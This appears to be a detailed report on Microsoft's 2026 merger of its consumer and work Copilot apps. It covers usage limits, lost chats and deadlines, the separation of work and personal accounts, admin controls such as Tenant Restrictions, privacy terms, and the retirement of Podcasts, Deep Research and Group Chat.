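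According to Office Watch, Microsoft acknowledged that some users would reach these limits sooner than before. On ElevenForum, the user whose Store app had updated reported reaching a daily limit after "maybe 100 replies" about a computer problem. Another person in the thread had largely stopped using Copilot because of the new restrictions.

Others in the thread disagreed. Two said they had unlimited use in a web browser without a subscription, and a third reported unlimited use with a subscription. They may have used Copilot less, or Microsoft may not yet have switched the browser users' accounts. A few forum posts are not enough to establish the size of the limit.

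Some limits still applied to paying users. On Microsoft Tech Community's *copilot chat* forum, a Microsoft 365 Premium subscriber described getting a warning about AI usage and reaching the limit soon after. The subscriber could not find out how much of the allowance was left, and Microsoft's support staff could not supply the numbers.

### Features interrupted during the move

Microsoft warned in August that some features might be temporarily unavailable during the rollout. It did not list them, so users found out which were missing by using the app or reading press coverage.

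One of the earliest changes affected the Windows 11 taskbar. In 2025, Microsoft had announced that people would be able to replace the Windows search box with one called Ask Copilot, which could find apps and files and start a chat. (Microsoft had removed a separate button with the same name from the Snipping Tool.) On 18 August 2026, Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* reported that Microsoft had withdrawn the search box from testing. In its list of changes, Microsoft called the withdrawal temporary and said it would "update the new experience and incorporate your feedback", but didn't specify the feedback.

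When testers updated their apps in August, Ask Copilot disappeared and the standard search box returned. The effect was small because only a limited group of testers had the feature, most of them business customers with the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Microsoft had also been developing a version for the consumer app, but had removed support for it a few months earlier.

In October, the migration interrupted Copilot in the sidebar of the Edge browser, where people can use it beside the web page they are reading. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Copilot migration can leave Edge Sidebar users without the AI assistant* described a message telling users that their Copilot was migrating to a "new experience" and that the move "may take a few days and require restarting Edge". Copilot would not work in the sidebar until the move was complete, and Microsoft directed people to copilot.com. Their chat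 history and settings were supposed to be available in the sidebar afterwards.

Several Windows Central staff members and some Reddit users saw the message. Microsoft had not explained which new experience it meant, and its help pages did not mention the sidebar. Windows Central reasonably connected the message with the merger, since the message said Microsoft would move the same things it was moving elsewhere. Windows Central criticised Microsoft for switching off the old version before the new one was ready, when it could have transferred the data in the background.

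The report appeared on 27 October, so Microsoft was still moving users ten weeks after account updates began. Some of them had to wait days for a function they had already been using. In the meantime, they could use the assistant in a browser tab or the Copilot app, but not beside the page.

Televisions lost Copilot altogether. Xcelcor reported that the versions for Samsung and LG sets ended on 1 December.

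### Missing chats and the December deadline

Some people opened the merged app and could not find their old conversations. Two users in the ElevenForum thread reported this by 10 September, and similar posts had appeared on Microsoft's forum by the end of November.

The posts describe different faults. One person wrote on Microsoft's forum that all their earlier chats had disappeared when the new Copilot arrived, and that new ones kept disappearing too. The new chats still opened from saved direct links, which suggests that Microsoft still had them and the app was failing to list them.

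In another case that looks more serious, a Windows 10 user lost conversations from July to September in both the desktop app and the web version, but apparently kept older ones. The user checked the account and the Notebooks section, then exported the account's data from Microsoft, but the missing chats were not in the export either. They may not have been moved yet, but the user had no way to tell.

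A third person had kept a catalogue of links to shared Copilot conversations as a personal reference library, and found that the links no longer worked. Microsoft had promised to move chats, which did not necessarily mean keeping every old link working. For someone who had put such links into research notes or documentation, this was much the same as losing the conversations.

The merger may also have affected Copilot inside Word, although Office Watch had said it would not change the assistant in the Office programs. A Premium subscriber reported that their chat history in Word and the writing preferences Copilot had learned disappeared on 16–17 October. The chats were still in the standalone Copilot app. The text-editing interface changed at the same time, so a redesign of Word's assistant is at least as likely a cause as the account move.

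The merger did not cause every missing chat. In March, five months before account updates began, a user complained on another Microsoft support site that a conversation from the same day had vanished from the sidebar (K G, 2026, *CoPilot disappearing new chats*). The later complaints are still credible, especially where the loss coincided with the new app, but they cannot show how common the problem was, because people with missing chats are much more likely to post than people whose chats moved without trouble.

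On 4 December, Xcelcor reported that personal users who had not yet moved had to sign in to the updated app by 31 December 2026 to keep their eligible chats and content. It published a screenshot of Microsoft's help page from that day and quoted Microsoft as saying that unmoved content "cannot be migrated after that date". The mid-August version of the page had no such deadline. Work and school accounts were not affected.

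Microsoft did not say whether it would delete the remaining chats after 31 December, so Xcelcor advised people to treat the date as final. Occasional users are most at risk, such as someone who saved a few useful conversations in the spring, never installed the new phone app and has not opened Copilot since. Signing in once should start the transfer, but they first have to learn of the deadline.

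Users have a deadline for starting the transfer, but Microsoft does not appear to have published how many accounts it has moved or when it expects to finish. Xcelcor found no instructions on Microsoft's help pages for exporting Copilot chats, so it recommended copying anything important into a document before the end of the year.

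## Work and personal accounts inside one app

Microsoft put personal and work or school accounts into one app but promised to keep their data separate. It told administrators in its August notice that data entered in the personal experience "does not flow into" the work or school experience, and that work data does not flow into the personal one. Microsoft repeated the promise on its help page for users and called the accounts "distinct by design".

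The promise covers only what Microsoft's systems do with data. An employee can still copy a paragraph from a work file and paste it into a personal chat. Critics of the merged app have worried more about this than about Microsoft itself moving data.

The evidence for the promise is Microsoft's own description of how Copilot works. In late summer, two administrators published tests of who could sign in to the merged app, but they did not test whether data crossed from one account to the other.

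### How the separation works

Work and personal use are separated by account rather than by app, as they were when there were two apps. Microsoft runs separate identity systems for personal and work accounts, and the account also determines where Copilot keeps a person's chats and which contract applies. In May 2026, Microsoft said that chats someone had in Microsoft 365 Copilot with a personal account also appeared in the consumer app, where the person could read but not continue them.

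For work accounts, Copilot handles prompts inside the part of Microsoft's cloud that holds company data. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Copilot runs safety checks on the prompt, searches the web if the company allows it, and passes the prompt and any search results to a language model. It saves the prompt and response in Exchange, Microsoft's email system for organisations, before the employee sees the response. Files the employee uploads go to OneDrive for Business, Microsoft's file storage service for organisations. With a personal account, chats stay in that account and uploaded files go to the person's own OneDrive.

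When Copilot searches the web during a work conversation, it sends a few words outside the company's space to Bing, which operates under Microsoft's consumer terms. In Microsoft's example, an employee mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, and Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Microsoft leaves out the names of the user and the organisation, so these searches do not end up in anyone's personal account. But a company may not want a confidential project name in a web search. By August, Microsoft (2026) was rolling out a control for this in Purview, its set of tools for protecting and auditing company data.

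People change accounts with a switcher in the left-hand menu. Fowler (2026), in *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access*, found that switching closes the current account and reloads the app with the other one, so a Copilot window shows only one account at a time. Teams, by contrast, opens a second window. Fowler also noticed a few bugs in Copilot's switching.

Microsoft also kept the app's application ID, which Entra ID uses to recognise the app when an employee signs in. Companies attach rules to these IDs, for example to allow sign-ins only from company laptops, so rules written for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app also apply to the merged app. Asböck, who had tested the early desktop version, found that it signs in under the ID of an application called OfficeHome, which fits the app's origin as the Office hub (*Restricting the new Copilot desktop app with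 Entra ID Tenant Restrictions*, on the blog Topedia).

These rules apply to employees' work accounts. They do not let a company manage what someone does after signing in with a personal account.

### How users can tell which account is open

Microsoft gave the app a different background colour for each type of account. In the web and desktop versions, the word "Work" also appears under the user's name when a work account is open. Work chats keep the green shield that employees already recognised as the sign of company data protection.

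Companies can add a footer with their logo to the chat screen. Administrators can label the logo "Approved by", "Provided by" or "Managed by", or leave it unlabeled. The footer is off by default, and at first a company could only show the same one to all its staff. Microsoft postponed the start of the release from July to August and expected to finish by mid-September. Some companies may therefore have had the merged app on employees' phones before they could add the footer.

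All of these cues except the background colour appear only with a work account. To recognise a personal account, people have to notice that the label, shield and footer are missing, or remember which colour goes with which account. This is harder on a phone, where the "Work" label does not appear.

### Blocking personal accounts

Some companies do not want staff to use a personal Copilot on work computers. Many could previously prevent this by blocking the consumer Copilot's web addresses. Fowler pointed out that this no longer works, because personal accounts can now also reach Copilot at copilot.cloud.microsoft, the address employees use for work. Blocking that address would cut off both personal and work access. Microsoft also advises against using network blocks to control Copilot Chat, since they can break the Office programs it is built into.

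Microsoft recommends Tenant Restrictions, a feature of Entra ID that controls which organisations' accounts can sign in from a company's devices or network, and whether personal accounts can. It existed long before the merger and was not designed for Copilot. Fowler had to work out how to use it, and first asked the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's administration site, but the assistant recommended a setting that did not exist.

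An administrator first creates the restriction in Entra ID and then has to make the company's devices obey it. Fowler described three ways to do this:

- **Global Secure Access**, Microsoft's service for routing company traffic, can apply the restriction everywhere it runs. Setting it up is a large project for a company that does not already use it.
- **A company proxy**, a server through which all web traffic passes, can block personal sign-ins. It would also stop an employee from opening a Hotmail account.
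- **A Windows policy** can apply the restriction to computers the company manages. This was the simplest to try, but Microsoft still classed it as a preview, and it does not cover employees' own devices.

Fowler and Asböck both tried the Windows policy and found that it kept personal accounts out of the merged app, but neither found it pleasant to use. The app showed generic sign-in errors or repeatedly asked for the password, without explaining that the company had blocked the account. Asböck sometimes had to find and close a hidden window to end the loop. When Asböck tried a work account from an organisation that was not on the approved list, the app showed a clear message that access was blocked.

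The restriction also affects Teams, Outlook, Word, Excel and the Edge browser. Asböck, who administers several tenants, lost access to some settings in the other tenants after turning it on, and recommended testing it on a small group of computers first. Changes to the rule for personal accounts, including corrections, could take 12 hours to reach devices, but Asböck could remove the whole policy from a computer almost immediately.

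Administrators could "continue to limit" personal accounts, as Microsoft said, but a company has no simple way to let staff read private email on its computers while blocking personal Copilot. Microsoft also does not support different personal-account restrictions for different users, so a company cannot use them to exempt its marketing team, for example.

### The Recall filter

Microsoft warned administrators that Recall exclusions for the consumer Copilot app would not carry over to the merged app. Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves snapshots of the screen so that people can search for things they saw earlier. Companies can list apps to leave out of the snapshots, and any that had listed the consumer app must add the merged app separately.

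This is probably because Windows identifies the apps on this list differently than Entra ID does. According to Microsoft's *Set a list of apps to be filtered from snapshots for Recall*, administrators enter either the name of the program file, such as "ms-teams.exe", or the ID that Windows gives an installed app. The merged app is a different program, so the old entry does not match it. Administrators could easily miss this because Microsoft told them in the same notice that the application ID was not changing. That was true of the sign-in ID, which Recall does not use.

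If a law firm blocked Recall in the spring from saving images of the consumer Copilot app, Recall could still begin saving images of Copilot chats after the desktop update, including chats under work accounts. This would continue until the firm added the new app to its list of blocked apps and restarted the computers. The problem affects only computers where Recall is turned on.

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced a Purview control that offers some further protection by keeping sensitive content out of Recall snapshots. It is off by default, so it helps only companies that have set it up.

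### A client contract in the wrong account

Suppose an employee of a consulting firm uses the merged app with a work account and a personal account. One evening, the employee plans a holiday with the personal account. The next morning, the app is still open, and the employee pastes in a client's contract and asks for a summary of the termination clauses.

Microsoft's promise holds in this case, because Copilot does not move the contract into the work account or take anything else from it. But the text of a confidential document is now in an account that the firm does not control. Most of the firm's protections would not catch this:

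| Control | Would it catch the paste? |
|---|---|
| Separation between accounts | No. It keeps the contract in the personal account. |
| Background colour and missing "Work" label | Only if the employee notices. |
| Sign-in rules for the employee's work account | No. The employee is using a personal account. |
| Company records of Copilot chats | No. They contain only chats under work accounts. |
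| Purview's limits on web searches by work Copilot | No. They do not apply to the personal account. |
| Tenant Restrictions | Yes, where the firm enforces them, because the employee could not have signed in. |
| Software that monitors copying on the computer | Possibly, if the firm has a rule for this case. |

Of the listed controls, only Tenant Restrictions reliably prevent the mistake, and only on devices or networks where the firm applies them. The Windows policy would not help if the employee had the contract on a private phone.

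The firm would probably not find out unless the employee reported it. All IT Services, an Australian company that manages computers for small businesses, warned that an organisation cannot "see, manage or retrieve" data in a personal AI account. Office Watch reported that Microsoft had given an assurance that employers cannot see personal activity. This protects employees' privacy, but the firm has to rely on the employee to delete the chat.

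Some of Copilot's personal features could also use the contract. Microsoft may show ads to people without a Microsoft 365 subscription, and it chooses even general ads based on the latest content of the conversation. Unless users turn off the "One shared experience" setting, their Copilot chats can also influence what they see on Bing, Edge and the news site MSN. Microsoft does not describe this as giving advertisers the chat, but a firm that has promised a client confidentiality is unlikely to accept the arrangement.

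Asking a personal question from a work account exposes the employee instead. If someone asks about a medical symptom, Copilot records the question and answer, and Microsoft confirms that the employer's administrators can search for them.

### Whether one app makes the mistake easier

Critics warned about combining work and personal accounts before the merger started. In July, Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft will fold every Copilot product into one app this August* called the single app a "context-mixing risk", arguing that people would no longer be able to tell at a glance whether they were in the consumer or the work version. It advised confirming the active account before using the app with a work file open. Office Watch also expected mistakes to become easier to make, and All IT Services objected to having the two accounts one click apart on every device.

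Microsoft answered that the cues would become clearer and that security and administrative controls would stay the same. A blogger at futurework.blog who advises companies on Copilot agreed about the cues, reporting that customers most often asked, "but is this the safe one?" The blogger thought colours and a label were a better answer than a long presentation.

Collab365 Spaces' July criticism probably overestimated how well the old apps, with their similar icons, had helped people tell work and personal accounts apart. It also came before Microsoft announced the different background colours. Once people have learned the colours, they may well find them easier to tell apart than the icons.

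In August, Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft merges two Copilot apps into one new branded experience* reported that the name, icon and web address were changing together, but at different times on phones and computers. An employee with the new app on a phone might ask a colleague for help and find that the colleague still had the old one. The risk of confusion was therefore probably highest in the first weeks, when training materials were also out of date.

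Microsoft's claim that controls were unchanged is correct for work accounts, but it omits that every personal account now has a chat box. Before the merger, free personal accounts had none, so an employee who switched to one by accident had nowhere to paste a contract. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app already let people switch to a personal account, so Fowler was not quite right to describe it as formerly "enterprise only".

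Neither side has published figures on how often people paste work material into the wrong account. The merger removed one obstacle to this mistake but also added better warnings, and nobody has measured which change has the larger effect. Concern is most justified at companies that had blocked the consumer Copilot's addresses and did not notice that the block was no longer enough.

### Privacy terms before and after the move

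Former consumer app users came under different privacy rules when they moved. Most importantly, Microsoft no longer uses their chats to train its main AI models.

| | Old consumer app | Personal account in the merged app | Work or school account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, with an opt-out and some exempt groups | Not for foundation models | Not for foundation models |
| Keeping chats | 18 months by default; users could delete them sooner | Kept for later use; users can delete them | The organisation's retention policies apply |
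| Human review | Some chats, with no opt-out | Staff review feedback that users send | No standing access for reviewers, according to an older Microsoft page |
| Employer's access | None | None | Administrators can search prompts and responses |

Under the old rules, Microsoft could train its AI models on conversations, voice recordings and uploaded files after removing information that might identify someone. Users could opt out. Microsoft also exempted people under 18, people not signed in, and users in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea. It now labels these rules as applying only to the older version of the app.

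Microsoft says that prompts, responses and file contents in the merged app "aren't used to train foundation models", the large general models that Copilot runs on. Users do not have to change a setting for this to apply. Microsoft already made the same promise to people using Copilot in Word and Excel with a personal subscription, and still does. The likely reason the merged app has the same policy is that consumer app users moved into a Microsoft 365 product and came under that product's rules.

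The new promise covers foundation models, whereas the old opt-out applied to "generative AI models" in general, so Microsoft may still be able to use chats to improve smaller systems, such as those that filter harmful content. The promise also does not undo training that took place before someone moved. People who still use the old phone app remain under the old rules and have to opt out to keep their chats out of training.

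Microsoft was less clear about changes to some of the other rules. It used to say that staff and trained experts might review some conversations to investigate suspected violations and to improve Copilot. In its transparency note of 18 August, Microsoft (2026) described automated scanning of uploaded files and staff reading users' feedback, but did not repeat that statement. The omission alone does not show that human review has ended.

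The merged app may keep shared images and saved memories for longer than the old one. Microsoft previously said it did not store images shared with Vision after the session. In the August note, it promised to delete them within 30 days of the conversation, although the two statements may describe different ways of sharing an image. Turning off personalisation in the old app made Copilot forget what it had remembered about the user. In the merged app, turning off saved memories only stops Copilot from adding new ones, and users have to delete the existing ones themselves.

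Copilot can also draw conclusions about a user from earlier chats. If the user turns off the "Chat history" setting, Microsoft deletes these conclusions after 30 days. For employees, the setting may also cover what Copilot has learned from their work content.

The contracts for personal accounts changed less than the privacy rules. The Microsoft Services Agreement and the Copilot Terms of Use cover personal accounts in the merged app. Microsoft (2025) published a version of those Copilot terms in October 2025, ten months before the merger. Microsoft (2026) revised the Services Agreement, effective 30 September, but that agreement covers its consumer products generally.

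Work accounts come under separate contracts between Microsoft and the organisation (the Data Protection Addendum and the Product Terms). Under these, Microsoft is a "data processor", handling the data on the organisation's behalf. The organisation can decide how long to keep chats and can search them in an investigation. On an older page about the paid work product, Microsoft also ruled out standing access to customer data for human or automated abuse review. A work account therefore gives an employee more protection from Microsoft but less privacy from the employer.

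### Using a personal subscription on work documents

Microsoft allows people to use a Copilot subscription they pay for themselves on their employer's documents. Under Microsoft's rules, the personal account gives them the right to use Copilot, while the work account controls access to the document and determines how Microsoft protects it.

The owner of a Microsoft 365 Personal, Family or Premium subscription can add their personal account alongside their work account in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote. This does not depend on the merged app. Microsoft presents it as a way for employees without a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence to use the assistant at work. Administrators can audit what Copilot does with work files.

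Employees get fewer features this way than with a licence from their employer. According to Microsoft, they can ask about the document they have open, have Copilot edit it, search the web if the company permits it, and create drafts from documents they select. Copilot cannot search the company's emails, meetings and other files, or answer questions about documents that are not open.

The setting "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents" is on by default, so companies that do not want the feature have to turn it off. Microsoft always disables it for US government customers in its special clouds and for the version of Microsoft 365 that 21Vianet runs in China. Microsoft correctly argued that "IT holds the switch", but administrators have to know about the setting to use it. Tenant Restrictions may also prevent use of the feature, since they block personal sign-ins in the Office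 programs.

The same document can fall under different rules depending on where an employee uses Copilot. If the consulting firm's employee opens the client contract in Word with the work account and uses Copilot through a personal Premium subscription, the firm's data protection applies and its administrators can check what happened. If the employee pastes the contract's text into the merged app while signed in to the same personal account, Microsoft's consumer terms apply and the firm cannot see what happened. An employee who has learned that a personal Copilot is acceptable for work documents in Word could reasonably but wrongly assume the same of the Copilot app.

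## The end of Podcasts and consumer Deep Research

On 18 August 2026, the day it began moving accounts to the merged app, Microsoft ended two consumer Copilot features it had announced sixteen months earlier. Podcasts turned a topic into a spoken conversation, and Deep Research wrote long reports. Microsoft removed Podcasts for everyone, including paying subscribers. Deep Research has a close successor called Researcher, but individuals need one of Microsoft's more expensive subscriptions to use it.

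### What Podcasts did

Microsoft suggested two uses for Podcasts in its April 2025 announcement, *Your AI Companion*. Copilot could compare options for a holiday or a house purchase, or it could explain a study or websites that the user supplied. Listeners could talk to Copilot while an episode played.

According to Microsoft's *Copilot Podcasts*, a help page from mid-2025, users of the early version asked in the chat for a podcast on a topic, such as fun facts about dinosaurs. Copilot gathered material from the web through Bing, made the episode and sent a phone notification when it was ready. It could not yet work from a file or link, and it made podcasts only in English. Users could not share episodes and could go back to only the five most recent ones. Microsoft later added a library and links for sharing.

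Anyone could listen to an unlimited number of ready-made Podcasts episodes. Users could also request one custom episode a month without signing in, or a limited number each week with a free account. Microsoft used the feature to help sell Copilot Pro, its paid plan for individuals at the time, by letting subscribers request almost as many episodes as they liked.

### The changed advice on saving episodes

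TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) noted that Podcasts had the firmest deadline of the features Microsoft was dropping. Podcasts ended for all users on 18 August, even those whose accounts did not move until October, whereas features such as Group Chat ended for each user when Microsoft updated that user's account. Saved podcast episodes became inaccessible and shared links stopped working.

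Microsoft changed its advice on whether people could keep their episodes:

| Version of the help page | Can users save their podcasts? |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | No. Podcasts has no export option. |
| Early August 2026 | Yes. Users can download episodes individually from the podcast library on the web. |
| After the retirement | No. The episodes are no longer available. |

In July, Microsoft said definitively that podcast episodes existed only inside Copilot. In August, it reversed this answer without changing the rest of the page or mentioning the correction. It also did not say whether the option to download episodes was new or it had overlooked an existing one.

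Suppose a student had made twelve episodes to revise for an exam. If they read the help page in July, they would have concluded that all twelve would be lost and had little reason to check again. If they did return in early August, they had about two weeks to download the episodes from Copilot on the web. They had to download each one separately because, according to Office Watch, there was no way to export them all at once. Classmates who had only a link needed their own copy of the file, because the link would stop working.

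News coverage repeated the July answer. Windows Central criticised Microsoft for ending Podcasts without a way to download old episodes, and Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Copilot Deep Research and Podcasts* told readers that they could not keep them. On 18 August, Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Copilot* listed this claim among the things that many reports had got wrong. That was a little unfair, because the earlier reports matched Microsoft's advice at the time. But the correction came on the last day, when anyone who had trusted those reports may already have given up on saving their episodes.

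After the retirement, Microsoft told users that they could no longer export or save old episodes. It offered no paid version of Podcasts to replace the free one.

The closest equivalent to Podcasts is the "audio overview" in Copilot Notebooks, where people collect documents on a subject and ask Copilot about them. The overview turns a notebook's contents into a conversation, which the user can save to OneDrive. In June 2026, Microsoft offered audio overviews only to people with work or school accounts. Personal, Family and Premium subscribers could use Notebooks but could not make audio overviews.

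### How Deep Research worked

Microsoft introduced Deep Research in May 2025, in English, for Copilot Pro subscribers (*Release Notes*, 2025). In late June it added the feature to the Windows app, still only for those subscribers. By October, Deep Research was free to anyone who signed in, with a larger allowance for subscribers to Microsoft 365 Personal, Family and Premium.

Microsoft's *Conversation modes*, a help page from that October, explained how Deep Research worked. The user typed a question and chose the mode from a menu beside the prompt box. Copilot then searched the web, compared what it found and wrote a detailed report with citations, displaying its reasoning as it worked. This took up to ten minutes, compared with up to ten seconds in "Think Deeper" mode. The user could ask follow-up questions in the same mode.

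In one of Microsoft's example prompts, a family of four choosing between North Carolina, Colorado and Oregon asked Copilot to compare living costs, taxes, healthcare and schools in the three states. Answering properly would mean finding and comparing about a dozen pieces of information, which is slow work for a person.

Microsoft announced that Deep Research would retire "starting August 18", but some people lost access sooner. When a reporter tried to use it before that date for Windows Central's *Free Copilot is turning into a demo*, Copilot replied that it could no longer turn the mode on.

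Deep Research users kept their old work, unlike Podcasts users. Microsoft promised in *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* not to delete saved reports. Premium subscribers can find theirs in Researcher, and Personal and Family subscribers in their chat history. Users can also open and save the reports in Word.

Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Copilot’s free Deep Research AI tool is going away* was therefore wrong that readers would have to pay to access their old reports. Microsoft gave no separate instructions for people without a subscription, but its promise not to delete reports was general. Their chats also move to the merged app, so the chat history is the obvious place for them to look.

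### How Researcher differs

Researcher produces much the same kind of report as Deep Research, and Microsoft described the two as "very similar experiences". In the merged app, a subscriber opens Researcher from the list of agents and types a question. Researcher may respond with clarifying questions, which the subscriber can answer or skip. It then searches for sources, analyses them and writes a report with headings, citations and sometimes charts. The subscriber can edit or share the report, or base a presentation on it.

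The biggest difference between Deep Research and Researcher is their sources. Deep Research worked mainly from the web, although Microsoft's original announcement also mentioned documents and images. At work, Researcher can also use the files, emails, meetings and chats that the employee already has permission to see. For example, an employee could ask it for a report on their own contribution to a project, which Deep Research could not write. If an administrator allows it, employees can also use Anthropic's Claude models in Researcher.

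These advantages matter much less to someone at home. Windows Central described Researcher as a tool for business users, and Microsoft promises access to emails and meetings only "at work". The family comparing three states would get a similar report from either tool, so the main change for them is the price.

### What Researcher costs

Microsoft had been selling Researcher to individuals for ten months before it retired Deep Research. It launched Microsoft 365 Premium, which included Researcher, on 1 October 2025 at $19.99 a month (Microsoft, 2025). Premium combined the Family plan with Copilot Pro (Neowin, *Meet Microsoft 365 Premium*). Its subscribers had both research tools until August 2026, when they lost Deep Research but kept Researcher.

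Notebookcheck listed the same US price for Premium on the day of the retirement, along with the prices of the cheaper plans. In October, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Pro vs Premium* (2026) reported that Premium still cost about $200 a year and covered a new plan above it, Microsoft 365 Pro.

| Plan for individuals | US price | New research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | $0 | No |
| Microsoft 365 Personal | $9.99 a month | No |
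| Microsoft 365 Family | $12.99 a month | No |
| Microsoft 365 Premium | $19.99 a month or $199.99 a year | Yes, with Researcher |
| Microsoft 365 Pro (new in October 2026) | $99.99 a month | Yes, with Researcher |

A Personal subscriber has to pay twice as much per month to write new reports, and a Family subscriber has to pay $7 more.

The Pro plan is hard to justify for research alone. It costs about $1,200 a year, six times as much as Premium, and Office Watch found that the only extras were more storage and higher limits on AI use. Microsoft calls these limits "extensive" for Premium and "highest" for Pro but gives no numbers, so subscribers cannot tell in advance how many more reports the extra $1,000 would buy.

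Premium may become better value for families. In mid-October, Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 Family Copilot Sharing* (2026) reported that Microsoft would open Copilot to every member of a Family or Premium plan, not only the person who bought the plan. The household would share one allowance. Microsoft had not announced the allowance's size or a start date.

### Little use or a higher price

Some commentators thought Microsoft was removing features that few people used. Others thought it was removing free features so that people would pay for them. The first explanation fits Podcasts better, and the second fits Deep Research better.

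Microsoft does not appear to have published usage figures for either feature, and its retirement pages contain none. Office Watch called the dropped features "underperforming" but gave no numbers. Outside estimates of Copilot's audience cover the whole app, so they don't show how much either feature was used.

Microsoft also gave no reason for ending the two features. Its help page on Podcasts originally included the question of why the feature was no longer available, but the answer only repeated that it was being retired. After the retirement, Microsoft shortened the question to "What happened to Podcasts in Copilot?" Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* did give brief reasons for the other cuts.

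The best evidence that Podcasts performed poorly is the leaked July memo, in which Andreou listed it among the things that were not working. Microsoft's decision to remove Podcasts from every plan also suggests this. If the company had wanted to charge for the feature, it could have kept it for Premium subscribers, who already expected higher limits on Copilot. Thurrott also considered Podcasts less essential than Deep Research.

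"Not working" could mean that few people used Podcasts, or that it cost too much to run for the number who did. Podcasts also fitted poorly with Andreou's aim of concentrating on "real work", although Microsoft evidently sees some use for spoken summaries in an office, since it kept them for employees.

Unlike Podcasts, Deep Research is still available from Microsoft in nearly the same form, but at a higher price. Windows Central argued that the free Copilot had become "a glorified demo" for paid products. Its reporter had covered two other Microsoft features that week that now required a business account or a paid licence. Tom's Guide described Deep Research as a free feature that Microsoft was replacing with a paid one, while Office Watch called it a paid feature that was moving up a tier.

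Each description leaves out part of the history. Deep Research was first a paid feature, then free within limits, and its successor is paid again. Personal and Family subscribers, whose plans had included a larger Deep Research allowance, arguably lost the most.

Microsoft had a practical reason to drop Deep Research: it was moving consumers into an app that already contained Researcher, and a second tool for the same job would have made the merged app more confusing. That doesn't explain why Microsoft restricted Researcher to its more expensive plans. It could have given everyone else a few Researcher reports a month, much as it had done with Deep Research. Windows Central favoured this approach, with basic versions of features for free users and better ones for subscribers.

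Cost may help explain the restriction, though Microsoft has not given it as a reason. A report could take an advanced model up to ten minutes, far longer than an ordinary answer, and Microsoft was short of computing capacity in 2026. Charging for reports would bring in money and reduce demand.

Low use explains the end of Podcasts better than the end of Deep Research. Microsoft continued to promote in-depth reports to Premium subscribers, which suggests that it thought some people would pay for them. This doesn't prove that Deep Research was popular, because Microsoft had already built Researcher for businesses and could offer it to individuals without developing a separate product.

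It is also doubtful that many people will upgrade for Researcher alone, because similar tools are free elsewhere. Tom's Guide listed seven free alternatives, including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the search service Perplexity. Another on the list, Google's Gemini Notebook, can turn a user's documents into audio, so it could also replace much of what Podcasts did. Office Watch suggested Copilot Notebooks as the nearest free substitute within Copilot, but in June Microsoft had listed Notebooks as available only to subscribers and licensed employees.

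## The end of Group Chat and Copilot Labs

Unlike Podcasts, Group Chat and Copilot Labs ended one account at a time. Group Chat let several people share a conversation with Copilot, and Copilot Labs let users try experimental features. Microsoft gave clear instructions for saving work from Labs but published two conflicting descriptions of what would happen to old group chats.

### What Group Chat was for

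Microsoft launched Group Chat in the United States on 23 October 2025, under the name Groups, alongside eleven other new Copilot features. Suleyman (2025), in *Human-centered AI*, presented it as a way for friends, classmates or colleagues to plan, write and study together. One person started a session and sent out a link, and up to 32 people could take part in the same conversation. Copilot could summarise the discussion, suggest options, count votes and divide up tasks.

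Five friends planning a weekend away could use Group Chat to talk to Copilot together. One could ask for three towns within two hours' drive, and the others could add their budgets and objections. Copilot could then count the votes and suggest who should book what. Without Group Chat, one friend would have had to ask all the questions and copy the answers into a messaging app.

Microsoft hoped the feature would set Copilot apart from its competitors. "AI should be social, not isolating," Suleyman wrote, predicting that some companies would focus entirely on one-to-one conversations. He also said that Microsoft was developing ways to measure how much an AI improves a group chat, but gave no results. Andreou expected most groups to have only two or three members, according to OODA Loop's *Copilot is getting more personality with a ‘real talk’ mode*, a summary of an article in The Verge.

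Windows Central (2025) reported that Microsoft had brought the idea for Group Chat over from GroupMe, its group messaging app. Four days after Group Chat launched, *Introducing Teams Mode for Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Herskowitz, 2025) announced a version for work, which let employees add colleagues to a Copilot conversation in Teams.

Some group chats began as private conversations. *How do I bring attention to a significant oversight or problem* (Todd, December 2025) describes a conversation of three to four hours with Copilot about the design of a computer system. Todd wanted to let other people read it, but the link invited them to join it. After Todd chose "End group chat", the whole conversation disappeared from the list. This is a single complaint from eight months before the merger, but it shows that a group chat could contain hours of one person's work, so users needed to know whether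 old group chats would survive.

### Two answers about old group chats

In August 2026, Microsoft described what would happen to group chats on two help pages. One was a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) about retiring features, and the other was an overview of the merger. Dated copies of the pages give different answers:

| Copy of the help page | The user's own messages and images | Other participants' prompts and images |
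|---|---|---|
| FAQ, 13 August | Lost | Lost |
| Overview, 15 August | Kept in a one-to-one chat | Lost |
| FAQ, 28 August | Lost | Lost |

Microsoft said in the FAQ that users would lose their group chat history or content. In the overview, it said each group chat would "appear as a one to one conversation with Copilot". Users could still read their own part of the conversation but could not continue it as a group.

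The five friends would lose the whole plan if the FAQ was right. If the overview was right, each would keep their own questions and images but lose the budgets and objections the others had typed. Microsoft did not say whether Copilot's replies to the other participants would remain. If they did, each user would see those replies without the questions that prompted them.

Press reports also disagreed. GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) reported that group threads, messages and images would disappear, and TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reported the same. Notebookcheck reported that the chats would become one-to-one conversations. Campus Technology and Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps* (2026) also reported this, in almost identical text. The number of reports on each side does not settle the matter, because they appear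 to repeat one of Microsoft's two answers rather than test what happened.

The FAQ's answer is better supported. Between 13 and 28 August, Microsoft edited the part about Group Chat to add the start date for account updates and more detail about guests, but kept the warning that threads, messages and images "will not carry forward". By then it had been updating accounts for ten days, so it had time to notice a mistake.

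Still, the overview described the conversion in too much detail to dismiss as a wording error. Microsoft may have planned to convert the chats and then changed its mind, or different teams may have written the two pages. The chats were probably lost, but this is unconfirmed because users do not appear to have publicly reported what happened to them after the update.

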